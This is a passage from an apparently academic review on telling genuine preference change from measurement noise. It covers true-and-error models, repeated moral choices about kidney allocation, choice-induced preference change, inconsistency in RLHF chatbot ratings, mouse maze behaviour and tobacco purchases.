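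0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × c = 0.10 + 0.8c.

If the observed figure is 16%, then 0.16 = 0.10 + 0.8c, so c is 0.075. About 7.5% of true preferences changed, less than half the 16% that someone who ignored error would infer.

Errors may be more common for one option than for the other. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 people judge each choice four times and fitted two error rates per choice. He used them to test whether people who broke basic rules of rational choice, for example by choosing a plainly worse gamble, did so by preference or by mistake.

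Birnbaum and Wan (2023), in *MARTER*, extend the approach to gradual change. In their model, the parameters behind a person's preferences vary randomly over time, and the person's answers can differ from the resulting preferences because of error. This variation is close to preference drift, although some parameters in models of risky choice describe how people judge probabilities rather than what they value.

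Some of the data are hard to explain without such changes. In earlier experiments by Birnbaum, a few people reversed their answers to all 20 questions between one block of trials and another. If each answer were an independent draw with a fixed probability, the chance of this for any given pair of blocks would be at most about one in a million. However, someone who mixed up the two response buttons for a whole block would produce the same reversal.

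Critics reject the assumption that people have a single true preference within a session. In rival models, a person holds a mixture of preference orders and draws a new one from it for each choice, so two answers in one session can differ without either being a mistake. Defenders of these models reported that two of Birnbaum's tests against the models failed on the two-thirds of the data he had not analysed. They also found that their model fitted equally well if they allowed for a warm-up period at the start of the experiment.

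Errors that persist through a session can be mistaken for preference change. Suppose someone's preferences never change, but in about 4% of sessions they misread a question both times, or a passing mood reverses both answers. Together with the ordinary errors, this also produces disagreement of 10% within sessions and 16% between them. Memory can produce the same gap. If independent answers would disagree 16% of the time, but people remember and copy their earlier answer in three of every eight repeats within a session, disagreement within sessions falls to 10%, and the gap again looks like evidence of change between sessions.

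Varying the gap between sessions helps separate drift from passing moods. If moods are unrelated from one session to the next, disagreement stays at 16% however far apart the sessions are. If the true preference has a 7.5% chance of reversing before each new session, disagreement rises to about 29% across four steps. In one of Birnbaum's experiments, 21 of 22 participants reversed more of their answers between sessions that were further apart, and the trend was statistically significant for 15 of them. Moods confined to single sessions could not produce that trend, though moods that last for several days could produce some of it.

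### Choosing who receives a kidney

Two studies repeatedly asked people about moral choices that an AI system might learn from. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, which analysed data from 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the scenario, and 86% to 88% of the time when participants disagreed with each other.

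Misclicks and haste explain little of this instability. Participants were asked to confirm every choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated scenarios. In the scenarios on which participants disagreed, answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer on average. Answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

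Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Of these, 132 completed all five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and each contained 60 comparisons between patients who differed in eight respects, including years of life they would gain, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past crimes.

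Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient. Keswani and colleagues define response instability as the share of a person's answers to a scenario that differ from their most common answer. Instability averaged 6% to 20%, depending on the scenario, and was higher when there were more trade-offs.

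These figures represent more instability than they seem to, because the most common answer always accounts for at least half of the total. A person who tossed a coin for all six answers in three sessions would have an average instability of 34%, not 50%.

The researchers also measured whether each person's way of deciding had changed. For each session, they fitted a logistic model that predicted the person's choices from the patients' features, then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Their score for model stability is

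(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures. The table shows the four resulting groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
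|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also narrowed their focus |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with weights that kept shifting |

Less stable participants were also harder to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on some of each participant's choices and tested them on others. With one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a GPT-2 language model trained on choices from all the participants, the gap was 5 points, but its error rate was higher than that network's for every group.

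### How much of the instability is change?

Keswani and colleagues argue that response instability is more than random noise, because it was higher for difficult scenarios, for people who used more features and, to a lesser extent, for people who took longer. But a Boltzmann-rational person with fixed preferences would also reverse more of their answers in close decisions. In addition, the difficulty measure relies on weights fitted to a person's choices. Such weights are scaled by β, so a careless person can appear to find every scenario difficult.

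Keswani and colleagues could best test their data for drift by comparing disagreement within sessions with disagreement between them, as in a true-and-error model. Their design allows this because every repeated scenario appeared twice per session, but they pool all the repeats and do not report the comparison. If answers disagreed as often within a session as between sessions two weeks apart, response instability would not be evidence of drift.

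They also don't compare model stability with what fixed preferences would produce. Models fitted to 60 noisy choices would disagree even if nobody's preferences changed, because each session's errors shift the fitted weights differently. Boerstler and colleagues did include a baseline, by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule without errors. Models from different sessions of the simulation agreed on only 88% to 90% of comparisons on average. For real participants the average was 80% to 85%, depending on the experiment and the type of model.

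The remaining gap of several points could still be noise, since the simulated participants never made mistakes. A rough calculation for eight features and 60 choices assumes a person whose weights stay fixed. If they pick the patient they value less 10% of the time, logistic models from two sessions should agree on about 89% of random pairs. If they do so 20% of the time, agreement falls to about 83%, for a model-stability score of about 0.65. True agreement would probably be lower, because the calculation uses an approximation meant for samples larger than 60 choices.

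Noise could also produce the four groups. Someone who often slips answers the repeated scenarios inconsistently and produces erratic session models. The two measures correlated at 0.65, as one might expect if both partly reflected how noisy each person was. The shifting weights of the least stable group are weak evidence too. Keswani and colleagues sum the squared changes in the weights between sessions, and this total can only rise as sessions accumulate, even if every change is an estimation error.

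The 16-point gap in prediction error has a similar explanation. No model can predict a random slip, so if a person picks the patient they value less 20% of the time, even a model that represents their preferences exactly will mispredict those choices.

Other results are harder to attribute to steady noise. Agreement between session models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), whereas steady noise would make neighbouring and distant sessions disagree equally. For the least stable group, prediction error also rose with the number of choices since training, and the rise was statistically significant for networks trained on three of the four sessions the researchers tried. According to their regression, a network trained on the first session had an error rate of about 27% ten choices later and about 31% after 240. The narrowing focus of the more stable groups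 also looks like a real change in how they chose.

But these trends do not show that the reward parameter changed. If participants became bored, β would fall and later choices would be harder to predict. A researcher could distinguish boredom from drift in the reward parameter by training a model on the third session and testing it on the others. Drift would make the model's predictions worse for both earlier and later sessions, whereas boredom would make them worse only for later sessions, and the earliest sessions would be the easiest to predict.

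### Why choices rarely explain an individual

Even with a better analysis, each person gives too few repeated answers to show whether their own preferences changed. Three to five sessions give 18 to 30 pairs of answers to the same question within a session. If a person's answers differ in 20% of those pairs, the standard error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so an extra 6 points of disagreement between sessions would be too small to detect. All 404 people together give more than 7,000 pairs, which is enough to estimate how much preferences changed overall.

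Keswani and colleagues' deeper objection is that choices do not show why a person made them, a problem that collecting more choices would not solve. People who came to rely on one or two features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them. People who kept using many features inconsistently may not yet have formed a preference, or may have thought that such a serious decision required considering everything. The researchers conclude that choices over time rarely reveal which mechanism applies to an individual, and they call for data on people's reasoning.

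Interviews suggest what such data could add. When the interviewer asked for reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another said working hours should not matter, but then used them to judge how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. A model fitted to that person's choices would give working hours a new weight, although the person may have cared about quality of life all along.

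People's explanations of their answers can be unreliable too. Keswani and colleagues asked people who finished all five sessions to rate how important each feature was. The people with the most stable answers relied on few features but reported that more mattered. Repeated questions may also change the preferences they measure, since people often rate an option more highly after choosing it.

### Which changes an AI should follow

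Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral preferences, the later ones, an average or something else when those preferences change. They argue that it should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or inattention.

The more stable participants considered less of the information in later sessions. If this was because they were tired, the system should learn from the early sessions, but if they had worked out what they cared about, it should learn from the late ones.

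For participants whose answers remained unstable, Keswani and colleagues suggest presenting more scenarios until their preferences settle. If they prefer to weigh many factors each time, the system could instead follow their current preferences and show them where their answers to the same scenario conflict. They could then say which answer they stand by, or that the two patients have an equal claim.

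## Experiments on whether choosing changes preferences

If choosing something makes a person like it more, repeated questions can change preferences as well as measure them. Psychologists have run experiments since 1956 to test whether choosing changes preferences, and for about fifty years they counted the effects of noise as preference change.

### The free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm ran the first test. In his design, known as the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Researchers add the rise to the fall and call the total the spread.

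Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the spread as a way of relieving discomfort. A person who picks one of two similar posters has accepted its faults and given up the other's good points, and can ease the discomfort by valuing the chosen poster more and the rejected one less. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory instead holds that people learn what they like partly by noticing what they choose. Researchers using either theory took the spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences, and they found it again in dozens of later experiments.

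### How fixed preferences produce a spread

Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person rates two posters 5 out of 10. The person actually values them at 6 and 4, but the first rating was a point too low for the better poster and a point too high for the worse one. The person then picks the better poster. The errors in the second ratings are new and average zero, so the expected ratings are 6 and 4. The chosen poster is expected to gain a point and the rejected one to lose a point, which gives a spread of 2, although the person values both posters the same as before.

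The choice matters because it shows which of the two equal ratings was too low. If the person picks the better poster only 80% of the time, the expected spread is 2 when they do and −2 when they don't, for an average of 1.2. The average falls to zero only if they choose at random. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) prove in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the average spread is positive whenever the first ratings are equal, the true values sometimes differ, and people tend to choose what they prefer.

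Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment with four-year-olds. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, and the researchers took any figure below 50% as a sign that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But if a child already prefers the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B), their full order of preference, including the third sticker (C), must be ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes before B in two of these, so if the three orders are equally likely, children with slight but unchanging preferences would take B only a third of the time.

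Noise can also produce the finer patterns that dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found a clear spread after difficult choices, but almost none after easy choices between a liked item and a disliked one. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, because an easy choice causes little discomfort. In the simulation, the difference arose because easy choices added little information about which item was better beyond what the first ratings had shown.

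Chen and Risen also offered a proof that noise produces a positive spread when the first ratings differ, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi found a mistake in it. Someone who first rates the posters 7 and 3, when the posters' true values are 6 and 4, will tend to rate them closer together the second time, so if they chose the better poster, the expected spread is −2. Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that because noise can push the spread in either direction, decades of consistently positive results are still evidence of a real effect. However, dissonance researchers mostly used items with similar first ratings, and noise does tend to produce a positive spread for those items.

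### Asking for the choice last

Chen and Risen added a control group to measure how much of the spread came from noise. Their participants ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. The control group made this choice after the second ranking instead of before it and did not know it was coming, so their spread could not be a reaction to choosing.

The table shows the average spread in ranks. The intervals follow from the standard deviations that Chen and Risen report.

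| Experiment | Choice between rankings | Choice after both rankings | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people, who received one print from their twelve choices | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 (−0.9 to 1.8) |
| 100 people, who expected to receive the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 (−0.05 to 2.05) |

In both experiments, the control group had a clear spread before making the choice. The second experiment suggests that choosing added about the same amount of spread, though the evidence falls just short of the usual standard (p = 0.06). The first is too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size.

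Brehm had also used a control group, but its members never made the choice, so he could not know which item they would have picked. Researchers who followed his method excluded anyone in the choosing group who picked the item they had first rated lower, usually about a quarter of the group, and compared the rest with the whole control group. Those they excluded were the people whose first ratings were most likely to be wrong.

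Chen and Risen applied this older method to their first experiment. Among people who made their choice between the two rankings and picked their 7th-ranked print, the gap between that print and the 9th-ranked one widened by an average of 1.36 ranks. Across the whole control group, the gap narrowed by about 0.1. The difference was statistically significant, so a researcher using the older method would have reported a preference change. But among the control participants who picked the 7th-ranked print, the gap had widened by 1.14 ranks before they chose.

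The control group's spread could also come from real changes in taste. If people's tastes had drifted between the two rankings for some reason other than choosing, their later choices would have followed their new tastes and produced the same spread. Chen and Risen argue that if drift were the whole explanation, and rankings measured preferences perfectly, the first ranking would not help predict the choice once the second was known, but they conclude that it did.

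Their figures do not support this conclusion. In the control group, 31 people ranked the two prints in the same order both times, and 28 of them (90%) chose the print they had ranked higher. Nine people reversed the order in their second ranking, and eight of them (89%) chose the print they had ranked higher the second time. People therefore followed their second ranking about equally often whether or not it matched the first, as they would if their tastes had drifted. But nine people are too few to show much, and noise still seems the more likely explanation, because both rankings took place in a single session and nothing obvious happened between them to change anyone's taste in art.

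### Choices that reveal nothing

Another way to remove the artefact is to make the choice unrelated to what the person prefers. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy a trip there would make them. They told participants that the names of two destinations would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one by pressing the left or right button, but only strings of symbols appeared. After each choice, the computer displayed two destinations and marked the one on the side the participant had picked.

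When participants rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for the ones they believed they had chosen (p < 0.03) and did not change for the ones they believed they had rejected. Noise in the first ratings cannot explain the rise, because the button presses could not reflect a preference for either destination. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice and neither rating changed significantly.

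The evidence is fairly weak, though. The gap between chosen and rejected destinations in the main experiment was not significant by the usual standard (p < 0.1). A regression across all three experiments did show that choosing mattered only when people believed they had chosen for themselves. The holidays were also hypothetical, and Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that choices with real consequences might give different results.

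The cover story suggests another explanation for the rise. Participants thought they had chosen by unconscious preference, so they could reasonably have concluded that they liked the destination more than they had realised. On that reading, which is close to Bem's theory, the false feedback changed people's beliefs about their own tastes but not the tastes themselves.

### The size of the effect

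Researchers compare such experiments using Cohen's d, which divides the average effect by the standard deviation of the measurements. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 free-choice studies estimated d at 0.61. Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from experiments that dealt with the artefact and obtained 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42).

Many more corrected experiments followed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, and estimated d at 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). This is about two-thirds of the uncorrected figure and clearly above zero. Enisman and colleagues found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. The experiments averaged only about 51 participants each, so a large experiment with a plan fixed in advance is a useful check.

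Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether choosing changes preferences, using lotteries with real prizes, and found no effect. They registered their analysis before collecting the data. Each participant first made eight choices, each between a target lottery and an alternative. For a randomly selected half of the participants, the alternative was obviously worse, for example because it offered the same prizes with a lower chance of the larger one. For the others, it was obviously better. The researchers could therefore decide who would choose the target lotteries and who would reject them, without deceiving anyone.

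Participants then chose between each target lottery and a new one that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse. People who had chosen the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times (p = 0.37). In the four pairs with the hardest trade-offs, the two groups picked the targets about 60% and 58% of the time. These figures come from 586 people, after the researchers excluded 132 who had chosen an obviously worse lottery at least once. The sample was slightly smaller than the 650 they had calculated they needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of d = 0.2.

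Unlike the choices in Brehm's experiment, taking an obviously better lottery means giving up nothing, so it should cause no dissonance. People also learn nothing about their tastes from it. The lotteries had exact prizes and probabilities, whereas someone rating Greece or Thailand has to imagine the holiday. The result therefore counts against the idea that the mere act of choosing makes an option more attractive. Difficult choices between things people find hard to value, which most of the positive studies examined, could still have this effect.

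### What changes when a rating changes

Even when choosing causes a rating to rise, the reward parameter may not have changed. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, suggest that the spread arises while people are deciding. In their example, a person rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. Taste doesn't settle the choice between them, so the person considers health and picks the orange. The person still has health in mind when rating the foods again, and rates the orange higher.

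This person might now put more weight on health. Or they might have cared about health just as much all along but failed to think about it during the first rating, in which case θ is constant and only the planner, here the person's attention, has changed. The corrected experiments cannot separate these two accounts, because in both, choosing raises the later rating.

To test whether their explanation could work, Lee and Pezzulo simulated the snack choices of 457 people from earlier experiments. In models that treated pleasure and nutrition separately, the spread was larger after difficult choices and when the two snacks had different strengths, as in the real data. But for difficult choices, the simulated spread was about three times the real one. A simpler model that used only overall value also produced a spread, purely from noise during deliberation. The simulations therefore show only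 that the explanation is possible.

In a 2023 reanalysis of earlier data, the same researchers swapped the first and second ratings. If noise of a constant size were the only cause of the spread, the two sets of ratings would be interchangeable. Instead, the later ratings contained more information about what people had chosen. This suggests that something changed between the two ratings, but people may have just become more accurate with practice.

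There is also little evidence that the effect lasts. Lee and Pezzulo cite work in which the spread was greatest during deliberation and had partly faded by the later rating. In one experiment, people rated items again three years after choosing between some of them. As a control, they made another set of choices after that rating. Izuma and Murayama point out that the later choices may have been more or less noisy than the original ones, so the two conditions were not properly comparable.

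### From groups to individuals

If a person rates two posters 5, chooses one and later rates them 6 and 4, an observer cannot tell from this alone whether the choice changed the person's preferences or revealed them. The corrected experiments can distinguish the two because researchers randomly assign people to choose before or after the second rating. If noise is equally large in both groups, it adds the same amount to both spreads, so subtracting one spread from the other leaves the average effect of choosing. The developers of an AI assistant would need a similar comparison to learn whether its suggestions change what users like.

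The subtraction does not show whether choosing changed any one participant's preferences. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, choosing appeared to add an average of 1 rank to the spread, but individual spreads had a standard deviation of more than 2.5 ranks in both groups. If the spreads were roughly normally distributed, about 27% of the people who chose between the rankings would have had a spread of 4 or more, as would about 18% of the control group. A spread that large is therefore only weak evidence that choosing changed a particular person's preferences. Izuma and Murayama estimate from earlier data that the usual measure explains only about 28% of the variation between people in how much their preferences really changed.

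The average also does not show how the effect is distributed across people. An average increase of 1 rank could mean that the spread grew by 1 for everyone, or that it grew by 10 for a tenth of people and did not change for the rest.

Researchers could instead study one person by having them make many choices, some before the second rating and some after. If the spread varied as much between that person's pairs as it did between people in Chen and Risen's experiment, researchers would need about 110 choices of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 rank. The result would still be an average over that person's choices, so researchers could not tell from it which items the person had come to value differently.

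## Evidence from recorded behaviour

Most of the records an AI system could learn from were not made to study changing preferences. The people in them were not randomly assigned to choose before or after a second rating, so some other feature of the record has to distinguish preference change from noise. Researchers have looked for such features in ratings of chatbots, the movements of mice and purchases of tobacco.

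### Ratings of chatbots

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare replies and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind they favour. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two collections of ratings for contradictions in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both scales run to 100.

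The study called a pair of similar prompts inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. It found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median person's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. A check in the paper's appendix applied the same similarity cut-off to a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, and 55% of them were inconsistent. The chatbot had given the same reply both times in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because one reply was better than the other.

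The best evidence is a set of 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs into four categories, borrowing the term "non-attitude" from Converse.

| Category | Cases | What the person is doing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | Giving a score without having a preference | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
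| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | Forming a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | Misreading the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Expressing a real view that has not yet settled | A reply that agreed with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

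The percentages describe contradictions, not ratings in general, because the researchers left out every pair that a person had scored consistently.

The scores did not determine the category. The researchers also coded the type of content, the quality of the reply, how many standards of judgement applied and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. The type of content mattered most. All 18 cases about greetings and other generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight about factual questions, but none of the other 18 cases were. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it would probably have appeared anyway, because their coding guide describes a typical non-attitude as generic or factual.

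The scheme also has no category for a preference that changed. The person who scored the political reply 63 and 85 may have decided between the two ratings that chatbots should be allowed to take sides. The paper's formal model doesn't let a person's preference about an item vary over time, and anyone who has a preference should give nearly the same answer every time. A person who changed their mind would therefore look like someone with no preference.

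If the scores for the greeting came in the order 10, 50, 100, a growing taste for polite greetings would fit them perfectly. We reject that explanation because we don't believe people's feelings about greetings change that much. That belief is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. It is reasonable, but it helps much less with political opinions.

The paper does not report how much time passed between ratings, so we can't check whether people contradicted themselves more after longer gaps. The matching also leaves out the rest of the conversation. One person scored a polite reply to their thanks at 100 and later at 50, perhaps because the advice before it had been better the first time.

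### Wording, inconsistency and noise

No one in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts that both asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems. Across three such pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

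For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average moved by only 1 point. The differences went in both directions, which suggests noise. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 80 to 65. Either the wording biased people in one direction, or many of them thought the second request was less dangerous.

The paper also reports that removing the least consistent people reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency has a different meaning here and is measured without repeat ratings. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of that person's scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and another asked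 what personal details it keeps about its students. The prompts' average scores were 28 and 51. Someone who scored them 10 and 80 would count as more inconsistent, but may only have drawn a sharper distinction than other people.

The reversals come from a simulation that drew five people at a time. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half. The paper does not report the total number of prompts behind the 18.6%, or how many verdicts would change if the simulation drew from a random half. Some verdicts would change even then, because the verdict on a closely divided prompt depends on which annotators answer.

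Removing inconsistent people could also remove people who changed their minds. Someone might score privacy prompts around 20 until a data leak exposes their records, and around 80 afterwards. Their scores would vary widely within the theme, so the filter would discard this person as unreliable.

Analysts could try to address these problems with a richer noise model. The standard model for comparisons between replies is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options, and analysts can give each person or item its own parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that the four categories call for different treatment: developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, repair faulty rating tasks and learn from genuine preferences. They add that the errors are not symmetric, because people who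 were more consistent than average gave harm scores 13 points higher than the rest.

The argument about treatment is the stronger of the two. A noise model could fit the 13-point gap by giving each person their own severity and β, and letting the two be correlated. But no such model could distinguish a non-attitude from a completely careless rating of something the person cares about, because β times the difference in value is zero in both cases. It would also miss a change of mind unless θ could vary over time.

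### Mice in a maze

Records of animals can be much longer. In an experiment by Rosenberg and others, ten thirsty mice spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 positions, one of which had a water port. Ten mice that were not thirsty explored the same maze without the port. The mice could return to their home cage whenever they liked, and most made over a hundred trips.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, used these records to infer how a mouse's goals change during a trip. They write the reward for being at position s, t seconds into the trip, as

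r_t(s) = α_{1,t} u_1(s) + α_{2,t} u_2(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map" that gives every position a fixed value, and each α is the weight on that map at time t. The weights follow a random walk, with a small random step each second. The mouse chooses moves by the Boltzmann rule, applied to the total value of each move. With two maps and a 20-second trip, the model has 294 numbers to estimate, compared with 2,540 if the reward at every position could change freely every second.

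Repetition makes the change identifiable. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, lined them up by the time since the mouse set off, and assumed that the weights changed in the same way on each trip. They fitted the model to 160 of the trips, so they had up to 160 decisions for each second, whereas an assistant would have one. But this approach only works for changes that recur on every trip, so it would not detect that a mouse was gradually losing interest in the maze over the night.

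For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with high value at the water port and another with high value at home. Water mattered more at first, and home mattered more after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many positions in the maze. The model predicted the remaining trips far better than two methods that assume a fixed reward. In simulations of the thirsty mice, 191 out of 200 trips reached the water within eight steps, compared with 199 of the real trips and none from either fixed-reward method.

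Ashwood and colleagues' model with a single map comes close to a fixed reward with changing noise, though they did not set out to test that. The model has no separate β, and with one map the relative values of the positions never change, so the single weight acts as a β that varies over time. Two maps predicted the held-out trips better than one for both groups of mice, so changes in noise alone do not explain the mice's behaviour well.

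Fixed preferences could still explain the thirsty mice's behaviour. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, as Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) note in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. A mouse that always liked both water and home would drink and then leave, because it could not get more water yet. The fixed-reward methods could not represent this, because they recorded only where the mouse was, not whether it had just drunk. Leaving memory out of the model caused the same problem in the example of the user preparing a presentation.

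The weight on home rose even for the mice without a port, which had nothing to drink. But a trip ends, by definition, when the mouse gets home, and because the researchers chose trips that resembled one another, the returns came at similar times. The model could therefore infer a growing desire to go home even if a mouse wandered at random.

It is also unclear whether the goals changed gradually. The random walk penalises each step in proportion to its square, so it penalises a jump within one second ten times as heavily as the same change spread evenly over ten seconds. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* calls such assumptions restrictive, though its own search for the fewest switches favours sudden changes. Pooling the trips also smooths out sudden changes. If every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, some after four seconds and some after eight,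 the average would still change gradually.

Sheng and colleagues reanalysed the thirsty mice's records with a model that switches between a fixed number of goals. A small neural network estimates the active goal from the mouse's movements so far, so a switch can depend on what happened much earlier. With three goals, the fitted model had one for water, one for home and one for exploring. It predicted held-out movements better than an earlier switching model with a shorter memory. Their main comparison did not include Ashwood and colleagues' gradual model, so it does not settle whether the mice's goals changed suddenly.

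### Errors that come in runs

Other experiments with mice suggest that noise itself can persist. In a typical task, a mouse hears or sees something and reports what it was by choosing left or right. Even well-trained mice sometimes get easy trials wrong, and researchers had usually treated these "lapses" as independent slips. In another 2022 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Ashwood and colleagues found that apparent lapses come in long runs.

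*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes a kind of hidden Markov model used to study decision-making in mice. The weights a mouse gives to what it perceives and to other factors, such as its recent choices and rewards, differ from state to state.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a mouse gets 10% of easy trials wrong. If its errors are independent, the chance of an error immediately after another is also 10%. But the mouse might instead spend 80% of its time in a state where it makes errors on 2% of trials, and the rest in a state where it makes them on 42%. Its overall error rate would still be 10%, but if the states last a long time, the chance of an error after an error would be about 36%. An observer who assumed independent errors would see more of them close together than expected, and might conclude that the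 mouse now wanted something else.

A change in attention is more likely. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switch between several performance states while they sort sounds or images, and links these states to how alert the mice are and how they move. An observer who measured alertness separately would have a reason to attribute a run of errors to the planner. An assistant has less evidence, though a user's response times might help in a similar way.

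### Purchases of tobacco

In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) asked whether British people smoked less between 1980 and 2000 because tobacco became more expensive or because their tastes changed. They relied on revealed preference, the idea that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another must like the first at least as much.

Suppose a person buys only tobacco and other goods.

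| | Tobacco price | Price of other goods | Basket | Spending | Cost of the other year's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £2 | £1 | 10 tobacco, 20 other | £40 | £37 |
| Year 2 | £1 | £1 | 5 tobacco, 27 other | £32 | £30 |

In year 1, the person could have bought the second basket and had £3 left over, but they chose the first. In year 2, they could have bought the first basket and had £2 left over, but they chose the second. No fixed preference can explain both choices if the person always buys what they like best and would always rather have more.

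Adams and colleagues then look for the smallest change in taste that removes the contradiction. They add a term α_t × (quantity of tobacco) to a fixed utility function, so that a negative α_t makes tobacco less attractive. The person then behaves as though their tastes were fixed but the price of tobacco were

p_t − α_t/λ_t,

where λ_t is the value to them of an extra pound. In the example, the contradiction disappears once this "virtual price" exceeds £1.40 in year 2, because the first basket then costs more than the second. The smallest taste change is therefore equivalent to a tax of just over 40p on each unit of tobacco.

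Adams and colleagues prove that changes in the taste for one good can explain any set of purchases, provided the person never buys the same amount of that good twice. Finding that a taste change can explain someone's purchases is therefore weak evidence by itself. Only the size of the smallest change that would explain them is informative, and the real change may be much larger. If tobacco had risen to £3 in year 2, the person could have stopped smoking without contradicting their earlier choice. The smallest taste change would then be zero, even if they had come to hate tobacco.

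The researchers applied the method to a household spending survey, using data from every second year to reduce the influence of habit. They followed people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, divided into six groups by education and how much they smoked. They also set each group's budget to just cover its previous basket at the new prices, which makes the test as likely as possible to find contradictions.

Adams and colleagues conclude that price rises alone cannot explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, more educated people moved further away from tobacco than less educated people. Among heavy smokers, the difference was not statistically significant.

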